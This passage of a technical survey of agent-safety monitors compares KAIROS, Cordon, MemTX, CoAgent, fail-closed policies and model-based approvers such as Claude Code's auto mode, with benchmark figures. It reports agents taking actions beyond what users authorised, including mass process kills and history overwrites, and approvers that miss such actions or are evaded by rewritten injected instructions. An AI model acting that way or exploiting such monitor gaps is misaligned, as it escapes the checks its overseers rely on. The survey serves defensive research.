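Traffic to the model's provider is an exception. The monitor logs it but always lets it through, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the provider is not working with an attacker.

For each effect $e$, the monitor follows this rule, where $\sigma$ is the record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far:

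$$\delta(\sigma, e) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if an operator's rule forbids } e \\ \text{release} & \text{if the policy vouches for } e \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy allows an effect if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, match values from a source the operator trusts, and if the destination is allowed to receive the data. Everything else goes to an oracle, which is a person or a separate language model that sees the user's task, the deferred effects, where their values came from, and what has happened since. The oracle can release only effects that the policy deferred, so it can't overturn a refusal. If the oracle gives no readable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

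Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| KAIROS refusing everything it would otherwise defer | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% |

The last row shows how much useful work depends on deferral. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself. Many of the other 17% were legitimate but used a value from an untrusted source, such as an address in an email that the user had asked the agent to answer. The oracle released all but one of these. Refusing the whole 17% instead cut the share of completed tasks by half, because a task can fail if the monitor refuses any effect it needs. The extra releases didn't weaken security because most attacks also used untrusted values, which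 the oracle could compare with the user's task.

The strict version removed both the waiting and the oracle, so the test doesn't show how many tasks KAIROS would complete if it queried the oracle about each effect immediately. Because AgentDojo simulates its tools, the researchers didn't use the virtual machine and instead converted tool calls into the events that the monitor takes as input. In separate measurements, the virtual machine added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request.

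KAIROS did less well on a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where defended agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for undefended agents. Much of the loss occurred because later steps needed an effect the monitor was still holding. When attackers could repeatedly rewrite their instructions to get past the defense, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of these were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's text in that document as part of what the user wanted.

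A stand-in reply from KAIROS can give the agent a false belief. If the agent receives "accepted" for an email and the monitor later discards that email, the agent's context still shows that it was sent. KAIROS can't erase this from the context of an agent it treats as a closed box, so it sends the agent a notice listing the effects that did not happen. As with *Trident*, a value from a trusted source can also be the wrong one. If the operator trusts the company's inventory page and the agent picks vol-17 from it, the policy allows the deletion unless the company adds a rule that forbids deletions without an approval.

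### Cordon: judging the effects of a task together

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) address harm that is visible only across several steps. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but if the summary includes the key, the message leaks it.

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and keeps three things for each task:

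- **Result lineage** is a graph of which results the agent used to produce which others. Here it links the logs to the summary and the summary to the message.
- **Shadow state** is a private view of the files. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else sees them.
- **The effect outbox** is a queue for messages and other outgoing requests.

At the end of the task, Cordon validates all of this together. It commits a transaction $T$ only under these conditions:

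$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \wedge \text{staged}(E) \wedge \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

$E$ contains the outgoing effects, $W$ the files that the task wrote, and $D$ the files that it deleted. $C_t$ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at the time of the commit, so a permission revoked during the task no longer counts.

The main test used 45 workflows that each caused a harmful effect when no defense was in place. Chen and colleagues adapted nine kinds of existing defense, such as approval prompts, sandboxes and output filters, and tested each on five workflows. Together these stopped 14 of the 45 before the harm occurred, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers chose the risks and adapted the competing defenses themselves, so the results are good evidence that Cordon handles the problems it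 was built for, but weaker evidence about problems nobody anticipated.

One of these cases closely resembles the storage company's problem. An agent runs a cleanup command in a folder where it has permission to delete files, so a sandbox allows it. Cordon first runs the command on the private view, counts the files it would delete, and discards all the deletions because the number exceeds a limit.

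Discarding staged changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git, a common version control program, left a median of 73 differences because Git didn't track everything the agent had changed. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. The average time for the 45 risky workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when an approver accepted every request, and fell to 23.6 seconds when Cordon stopped the risky ones, because those runs ended early.

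A crash during the commit is the hardest case to handle. Cordon first writes a list of everything it is about to do, and after a crash it uses the list to finish or undo the file changes. It can't undo a message it may already have sent, so it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the case for someone to review. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes the same limit for outboxes in general. Outboxes combined with services that recognize duplicates can stage messages and prevent double delivery, but they can't guarantee that effects at several services each happen exactly once.

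An agent with its own key can bypass Cordon, as it can other checks on tool calls. Cordon's guarantees also don't cover tools whose effects it can't observe. Waiting in the outbox lengthens the time between reading a fact and acting on it, so the storage service still needs its commit guard when a queued deletion arrives.

### MemTX: committing beliefs before acting on them

KAIROS and Cordon stage an agent's actions, while *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stages its beliefs. When several agents share a memory, one agent can issue a refund based on another's unfinished note. MemTX therefore separates writing a note to memory from accepting it as true.

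Suppose a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. The note starts as "tentative". To become "committed", it must pass four checks, which test whether:

1. its evidence is strong enough
2. it is still within its period of validity
3. it is consistent with other records about the same fact
4. everything it was derived from is still valid.

If someone later withdraws the note, MemTX also withdraws or quarantines everything derived from it.

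A gate then blocks irreversible calls, such as the refund, in two situations. In any transaction, it blocks the call if a tentative record exists that was not in the snapshot of memory taken when the transaction began. The agent's own uncommitted notes count as tentative records. In transactions labeled as having outside effects, the gate also blocks the call unless the snapshot contains at least one record with the highest status, "action-safe".

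Li and colleagues checked the program in all 5,530,160 possible states with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, and found none in which the gate or the withdrawal of derived records failed. This does not rule out failures in larger cases. Earlier checking had found that aborting a transaction left some derived records active, and they fixed that defect.

The second condition also doesn't require the action-safe record to be relevant to the action, so a verified note about a customer's address could satisfy this condition for a refund. Li and colleagues state that their main trials with language models tested only the first condition, because the memories in the test scenarios had not yet produced any action-safe records. In additional runs with both conditions, the results barely changed when the memory already held such records, but the gate blocked some legitimate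 work when the memory held none.

MemTX did well within those limits. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of nine methods that never caused a wrong refund with any of the five models tested. In a broader set of 90 cases, it completed the most tasks with four of the models, and about as many as the best alternative with GPT-5.5, the strongest model.

MemTX's failures show how a false belief can still get through. In one group of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. Every method failed all of these cases. In another group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent wrote it again in a new transaction. That transaction's starting snapshot already included the newer fact, so the note no longer counted as late, and MemTX compared only the authority of the two sources. A version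 guard has the same problem when an agent rereads a changed record and tries again.

MemTX improves the agent's beliefs but can't replace the monitor's check. If the old inventory page counts as a reliable source, "vol-17 is a test volume" could pass all four checks.

### When the agent has to see the real effect

Staging works only if the system can copy whatever the agent is changing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work where this is impossible. An agent repairing a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services, changes a setting and then watches how the services respond. A private copy of the cluster can't produce that response, and a stand-in reply wouldn't tell the agent whether the repair worked.

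CoAgent, which coordinates several agents working on the same system, therefore lets most changes take effect immediately and prepares to reverse them. Each tool has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. Saving must come first because the change may destroy the information needed to undo it. For example, a tool must save a database's structure and contents before deleting the database. The snapshot that the storage company requires before each deletion serves the same purpose.

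Some actions, such as sending outside mail or making a payment, cannot be reversed. CoAgent ranks the agents when they start and holds each agent's irreversible actions until every agent ranked before it has finished. This slows the agents down, but it prevents an agent from sending an email based on something that an agent ranked before it is still changing.

For other conflicts, CoAgent notifies an agent when a fact it has read changes, and the agent decides whether its plan is still valid. On ten sets of tasks with conflicting agents, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its success rate was within five percentage points of that baseline. Agents without any coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials. CoAgent guarantees a correct final state only if agents judge the notifications correctly, and a low-cost model misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials.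 The method therefore suits only reversible changes.

Builders can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a change on a small part of the real system. An agent could apply a new setting to one machine out of fifty, where it would see a real response and a mistake would do limited damage. That first change still needs its own grant and checks.

### What compensation cannot undo

A compensation is a new action, and it may not restore the earlier situation. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, catalog ways in which a sequence of successful tool calls can leave the world in a bad state. Four of them limit what compensation can do:

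| What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The original action may never have happened | A payment request times out, and the system issues a refund for a payment that nobody received | Find out the outcome before compensating |
| The compensation is incomplete | An agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel on a €1,500 budget, then can't get its money back for the flight | Check the total before booking, or place a temporary hold |
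| Another step relied on the canceled action | Invitations name a meeting room that the system has since released | Send the invitations only once the room is final |
| Someone outside has already reacted | A supplier starts work after receiving an offer that the company then withdraws | Delay the offer until the company has approved it |

The last case is the hardest because none of the company's tools can reverse what the supplier did. Sometimes the company can't delay the action either. An agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer, so the company can only limit in advance what the agent may offer.

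Even a complete compensation leaves some effects of the original action in place. Li counted a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer was out the extra money until the refund. If the company restores vol-17 from a snapshot, it recovers the orders stored before the snapshot was taken, but not the ones that customers tried to place while the volume was missing.

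*Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that a compensation has its own permissions and dependencies and can fail like any other action. A compensation also needs the same checks as other actions, because a mistaken belief can trigger it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it created a volume by accident might delete a volume that someone else made. The monitor should therefore allow a compensation only if the authoritative record shows that the original action took place, and should take the details of that action from the record.

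A builder also has to find out what each service supports, and current tools provide little of this information. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools listed in the official MCP registry. MCP lets developers mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, for example, but gives them no complete way to specify how to check a call's outcome, compensate for the call or hold it. Someone has to read each service's documentation and record the answers in the monitor's configuration.

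Given these limits, the storage company's cleanup could proceed in this order. The agent first takes the snapshots, which the company can easily delete later. It then edits a private copy of the inventory page, and the coordinator queues the deletions and the report. After validation, the coordinator sends each deletion with its own key and a condition that the volume is still idle. It then publishes the inventory changes and sends the report, using the storage service's record of deleted volumes instead of the agent's account.

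The company could make the deletions safer still by having the storage service disconnect a volume immediately but keep its data for thirty days, and letting only an engineer erase it sooner. If a service fails because its volume is gone, the team can recover the data within that period. The company still has to pay for the storage during those thirty days, and it can't use this method for personal data it has promised to erase at once.

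## Deciding what happens when a check fails or cannot decide

Suppose the company's approval record goes offline just as the agent asks to delete vol-18. The deletion may run only if *Granted*, *Approved* and *StateFits* all hold, and the monitor can't check *Approved*. The monitor can fail closed, which means refusing an action when the check on it fails, times out or can't decide, or it can fail open, which means letting the action run without the check.

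Failing open lets the agent's beliefs determine the outcome during an outage. If the agent mistakes vol-17 for a test volume, nothing stops it from deleting the volume. Failing closed prevents this but also blocks every legitimate deletion, and sometimes the blocked action would have prevented harm.

### What counts as a failed check

A builder has to list the possible failures in advance, because software often carries on after an unexpected error. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that checks developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data, blocks a prompt if its model takes longer than ten seconds, the service returns an error, or the filter can't interpret the reply. Missing information should also block an action. At its stricter security levels, the *Sovereign Execution Broker* treats a permission as revoked if it can't reach the service that lists revocations. Otherwise an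 attacker could cut the broker off from that service and keep using a revoked permission.

When the monitor reaches no verdict on an action, it should also record that. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls such an action "unevaluated". Counting unevaluated actions as compliant makes the agent look more reliable than it is, and counting them as violations makes it look less reliable.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measures how both settings behave during outages. Shaw's system, Oathpost, saves each decision to a database before it answers. If it can't, it returns an error, and a library in the agent's software applies the setting for that agent's role. The library refuses the call if the role is "closed", and if the role is "open with alert", it runs the call and saves a note that the call had no decision. In a test with 17,810 calls, Shaw shut down the database, the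 decision service or a store of usage counters for 20 seconds at a time. In closed roles, the library refused 364 calls, and no call ran without a recorded permission. In the open role, every call ran, including 103 that the service never decided on and 65 that ran before its decision arrived.

A slow database was almost as disruptive as a failed one. When Shaw delayed each message to and from the database by 50 milliseconds, only 173 of 1,415 requests in the closed role got a decision, because requests timed out waiting for the same lock. Oathpost fails open by default, so a company that wants its agents to fail closed has to change the setting.

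The surest way to fail closed is to give only the monitor the key to the storage service. The agent then cannot delete anything if the monitor crashes. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, warns against letting a controller run the model's raw command when the program that authorizes commands has crashed.

### When refusing does harm

Blocking the deletion of an idle volume does little harm, because the volume can be deleted later. But suppose a runaway job is filling the company's disks and will soon bring down the order system. If the monitor can't reach a record it needs and blocks the agent from pausing the job, the block causes the outage. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a control layer for robots, acknowledges that its own decision to fail closed has the same problem in time-critical work.

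Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $H$ the harm if it is, and $W$ the cost of waiting until the check works again or a person decides. The monitor should refuse when

$$p \cdot H > W$$

Strictly, waiting costs something only if the action was right, so the right-hand side should be $(1-p)W$, but the difference is negligible when $p$ is small. Here is the rule with invented figures for a one-hour outage:

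| Action | $p$ | $H$ | $p \cdot H$ | $W$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an idle test volume | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $0.10 | Refuse |
| Take a snapshot before tonight's maintenance | 1 in 100 | $5 | $0.05 | $20 | Allow |
| Pause a runaway job | 1 in 20 | $200 | $10 | $3,000 | Allow |

Of the three actions, pausing the job is the most likely to be wrong, but someone can resume a paused job, and waiting to pause it is expensive. The company could put off the deletion for 5,000 hours, or about seven months, before the delay cost as much as the expected loss from deleting without a check.

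Nobody knows $p$ precisely, so the break-even value $W/H$ is often more useful. For the deletion it is one in five million. The company should let the agent delete unchecked only if it believes the agent picks a wrong volume less often than that. It can't take this estimate from the agent, whose confidence is unreliable. A wrong action may also be more likely when a check fails, because both can have the same cause. For example, the enormous number that kept Shaw's hook from querying the decision service was also a sign of a bad request. If the company couldn't survive the loss, it should refuse the action even when the expected cost is small.

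The company should decide in advance what happens to each action when a check fails or can't decide, and store those decisions where the agent can't change them. *AuthGuard-R* refuses a robot's ordinary actions when a check fails, but it authorizes a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping motion, removing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. A separate policy lists these actions and sets narrow conditions on when the robot may take them.

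Stopping something can also be the riskier choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The storage company's emergency rule should let the agent pause only one job at a time, and only if the scheduler's data show that the job is filling the disks.

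### How often a strict monitor blocks good work

A monitor that fails closed can approve a deletion only while everything it depends on is working. If the permission record, the approval record and the storage service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available for

$$0.999^3 \approx 0.997$$

or 99.7% of the time. In a 30-day month, a single service is down for about 43 minutes, while the monitor is unable to decide for about 130. The assumption of independence makes little difference to this figure. If the failures never overlapped it would be exactly 99.7%, and if they always coincided it would be 99.9%.

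Independence matters much more for backups. Two independent copies of each service would reduce the 130 minutes to about eight seconds, but copies that rely on the same network can fail together. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) recommends backup routes partly because an attacker who can cut agents off from a checker that fails closed can halt them all.

Mistaken refusals can be a bigger problem than outages. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 attack patterns, such as a database search with a command to delete a table added to it. The monitor also applies the company's own policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls on a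 local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

An error rate of 1.2% sounds low, but an agent can easily make 100 calls in one task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one benign block is

$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 0.70$$

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. A true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6% would fit the data, which puts the chance between roughly 40% and 93%. The errors also weren't independent, since all six were legitimate database queries that used OR in their search conditions. An agent that writes such queries will be blocked repeatedly, while one that only reads files may never be blocked. Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for particular tools.

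Aegis also has a rule for calls it can't read completely. It unpacks nested arguments to a depth of 32 and flags a call as suspicious if anything is nested deeper, which caught an attack at depth 50. But the tests covered attacks, not honest mistakes. A well-formed request to delete vol-17 doesn't look like an attack, so a company would need its own policy about volumes to stop it.

### What the agent can do after a refusal

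Blocking a benign action does much less harm if the agent can carry on with something else. When Anthropic's approver blocks an action, the coding agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own approver, Caper, in *Shall We Approve?*. A user asked an agent to update a database with a project command that, unknown to the user, would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked the command, the agent backed up the database and ran only the update script.

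If there is no safer alternative, the monitor can queue the request until the check works again. It must then re-evaluate all the conditions. The queue also needs a time limit. Otherwise, the system could carry out an old deletion an hour later, after the agent has moved on to another plan. During Shaw's outages, 3.6% of all decisions came more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's library would have timed out.

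Meanwhile, the agent can keep working in read-only mode, for example by listing volumes and drafting the savings report, as long as its read access is harmless by itself.

Sometimes a person needs to override the monitor. Anthropic's approver is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The storage company could likewise have an engineer use their own account to delete a volume, and the storage service would record the deletion. The agent should have no way to invoke the override, because otherwise it could try the override after a refusal.

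The system also has to limit retries because, as *Harnessing Embodied Agents* points out, recovery software without a stopping condition can loop forever. Oathpost's library retries at most twice, and never after a request it has sent times out, because the service may already have recorded a decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. Aegis pauses the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a person to respond. A builder who copies this should treat no response as a refusal.

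### How well people decide

Several of these fallbacks end by asking a person a question. This helps only if the person reads it, and people who answer many such questions tend to stop reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically.

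Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

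The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also testing its own product. However, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some outside support for the result. It followed people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code, and found that reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code approved 9.1 percentage points more of it over time. Better code could explain part of that increase.

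People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants without a software background refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They answered only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people probably make better decisions when they review a few clear descriptions than when they review a long series of shell commands.

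Asking fewer questions did not help by itself. Another group in the same study first wrote 140 standing rules that could allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and 114 of those rules required a prompt. This group then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who had to review every action. In a simulation of fatigue, Kodathala and colleagues likewise found that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are about the actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so sending more routine actions to a person can make the whole system less safe.

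Many users respond to frequent prompts by weakening them or switching them off. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 include the following:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing.
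- 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Prompts that didn't explain the effect of a command were a factor in 31. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

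A builder can keep the check but reduce the number of prompts by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. For the prompts that remain, a trusted approval card can show what the action will do. People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

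### Anthropic's automated approver

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a language model that acts as the approver. It is now the default for new sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes how it works:

1. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as searching files or editing them inside the project. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
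3. Every other action goes to the approver, which first answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first answer is to block, the approver considers the same information again and reasons before it decides.
5. The action runs if the approver allows it. Otherwise the agent receives the reason for the block.

The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or reasoning. Anthropic withholds these so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It also withholds tool results, because attackers can plant instructions there. The approver was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

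This design blocks one way an agent's mistaken belief could affect the decision. The problem can return when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore also checks the instruction at the handoff.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
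|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the blocks on benign actions but let more of the dangerous ones through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the approver took this to cover overwriting the project's history. It made the same kind of mistake as the agent that read an engineer's chat remark as approval to delete vol-17. Anthropic tried to correct the approver's mistakes with different instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed the benefits.

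The approver can also fail to answer. The blogger finisky reports in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that auto mode treats a malformed reply, a service error or a timeout as a block. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation states that a Claude Code session starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available. This fallback is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of prompt that 86% of the testers approved when it showed a dangerous command.

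Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

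### Independent tests of model approvers

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. One independent test had already appeared in April, and researchers have run several more since.

That test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded those limits. One reason was that the agent made 36.8% of all changes by editing project files, which the fixed rules allow without sending them to the approver. The approver missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did judge and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's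 17% figure, because the workloads differed.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to find out why approvers miss so many excessive actions. They tested newer versions of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit, and the approver lets the agent delete a colleague's. Of the 143 excessive actions the agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

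Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the task covered, and had the approvers judge the same actions again:

| Approver | Excessive actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves received the sentence and repeated the tasks, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct, but a real user's instructions may not be. The result still supports giving an approver an explicit grant instead of asking it to guess what the user meant.

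A stated limit helps only if the approver can tell whether an action falls within it. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. Even with the limits stated, approvers missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, compared with 4% when they could. A builder who withholds tool results to keep out planted instructions can still avoid many of these misses by having the monitor look up the job's owner in the scheduler's records and pass only that fact to the approver.

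In one run, Codex's approver also allowed 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had identified as having little authorization, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Ordinary code could enforce the limit after the model has judged whether an action exceeds it.

One apparent improvement in these tests came entirely from failing closed. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's approver with the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5, the approver allowed 1 of 24 excessive actions instead of 10. But the new model had refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. Unevaluated actions need their own category because the stronger model would look like a better judge if only misses were counted.

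Wu and colleagues argue that approvers also fail because they judge a command by its text. For example, the command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents don't appear in the command. Caper runs each command in a private copy of the workspace with no network access and gives a language model a short report of what changed. It then keeps or discards the changes.

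They compared Caper with existing approvers on 682 tasks that could cause harm, and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files:

| Approver | Harm in general tasks | Harm in tasks with a hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Three general safety models | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
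| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its approver in this comparison, so the figures reflect its design more than the product Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues also built the hidden-danger tasks themselves. Their best evidence comes from harmless twins of those tasks, which differed only in the tool's code. Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had no report of the effects, and 1.0% when it had one. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about 400 times as long as Aegis takes for a call. It can't preview effects outside the private copy, such as a request to the real storage service.

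### Fixed rules or a model approver

The main argument for fixed rules is that their answers depend only on facts the builder has chosen. Persuasion can't change those answers, the same facts always produce the same answer, and a builder can test the rules thoroughly. But fixed rules work poorly in situations the builder didn't foresee. KAIROS completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks when it refused every action its rules didn't decide, and version checks likewise blocked many harmless writes. Fixed rules are most reliable when they test effects and authoritative records, as the conditions for vol-17 do. Rules that match patterns in a command's text are much less reliable, as Aegis's false alarms and CARE's results show.

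Model approvers can handle requests that nobody anticipated and can interpret an instruction such as "cancel my job" in context. But an approver can be wrong for the same reason as the agent, since both may read consent into the same ambiguous sentence. Explicit limits and verified facts reduce these errors considerably, but someone has to supply them, and once they have, a fixed rule can often make the decision without a model.

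Rules and a model work best in the order that KAIROS uses, where the rules decide first and the model decides only the cases they leave open. How good the model must be at those cases depends on how much harm a mistake can do.

Suppose the agent has permission to delete "unused test volumes". A volume has passed every rule, but it isn't clear whether the engineer would count it as unused. Say the agent is wrong about this once in 100 cases, a permanent loss of the data costs $20,000, and recovering the data from a copy kept for thirty days costs $1,000. The expected loss per deletion is then $p \cdot H$ multiplied by the share of mistakes that the approver misses:

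| Approver | Deletion is permanent | Data are recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $10 |
| Model that misses 54% (Claude Code's original decisions in Yang and colleagues' test, limits unstated) | $108 | $5.40 |
| Model that misses 17% (Anthropic's real cases) | $34 | $1.70 |
| Model that misses 8% (Claude Code with limits stated) | $16 | $0.80 |

Assuming that asking an engineer costs $5 in time and delay, the model is good enough for recoverable deletions if it misses no more than half of the mistakes. For permanent deletions, even the best model in the table leaves an expected loss of more than $5, so the company should also ask an engineer. But an engineer who caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, would alone leave an expected loss of about $173. Asking is worthwhile only if the questions are rare and clear enough that the engineer will read them. Keeping the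 data for thirty days cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20, which is more than any approver in the table achieves.

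## Testing whether a design keeps its promise

An approver's error rate doesn't show whether the rest of the system works. An assessor can also test the design rule directly by checking that the agent's beliefs don't change the outcome.

### Changing only the belief

The assessor sends the same request twice and changes only what the agent believes or says:

1. Set the authoritative records to a known state $s$, such as one in which nobody has approved deleting vol-18.
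2. Give the agent's notes, messages and stated reasons one story, $b$: the engineer approved the deletion.
3. Send a fixed deletion request, $e$, and record the decision and what happened to the volume.
4. Restore the records, change the story to $b'$ (the engineer said no), and send $e$ again.

The design passes if the decision $D$ is the same for every pair of stories:

$$D(e, s, b) = D(e, s, b')$$

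Here $b$ includes everything the agent writes, even a flag such as confirm=true. The assessor should replay a recorded request, because a model with different beliefs may make a different request.

This is a version of noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 for systems that hold secrets. Any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an observer. In the belief-change test, the agent's beliefs replace the secrets, and the monitor's decision replaces what the observer sees. As *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) explains, a violation consists of two runs, so the log of a single run can't reveal it. The property should hold only for the monitor, since an agent's beliefs should influence its requests.

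Suppose the storage company compares two designs. In design A, the monitor looks up the engineer's decision in the approval record. In design B, the monitor reads an "approval status" field that the agent's software fills in from the agent's notes. Vol-18 is idle and the agent has a grant to delete it, so the only open question is whether the engineer approved the deletion.

| Approval record | Agent's notes | Design A | Design B |
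|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | "Not approved" | Refuse | Refuse |
| No approval | "Approved" | Refuse | Allow |
| Approved | "Approved" | Allow | Allow |
| Approved | "Not approved" | Allow | Refuse |

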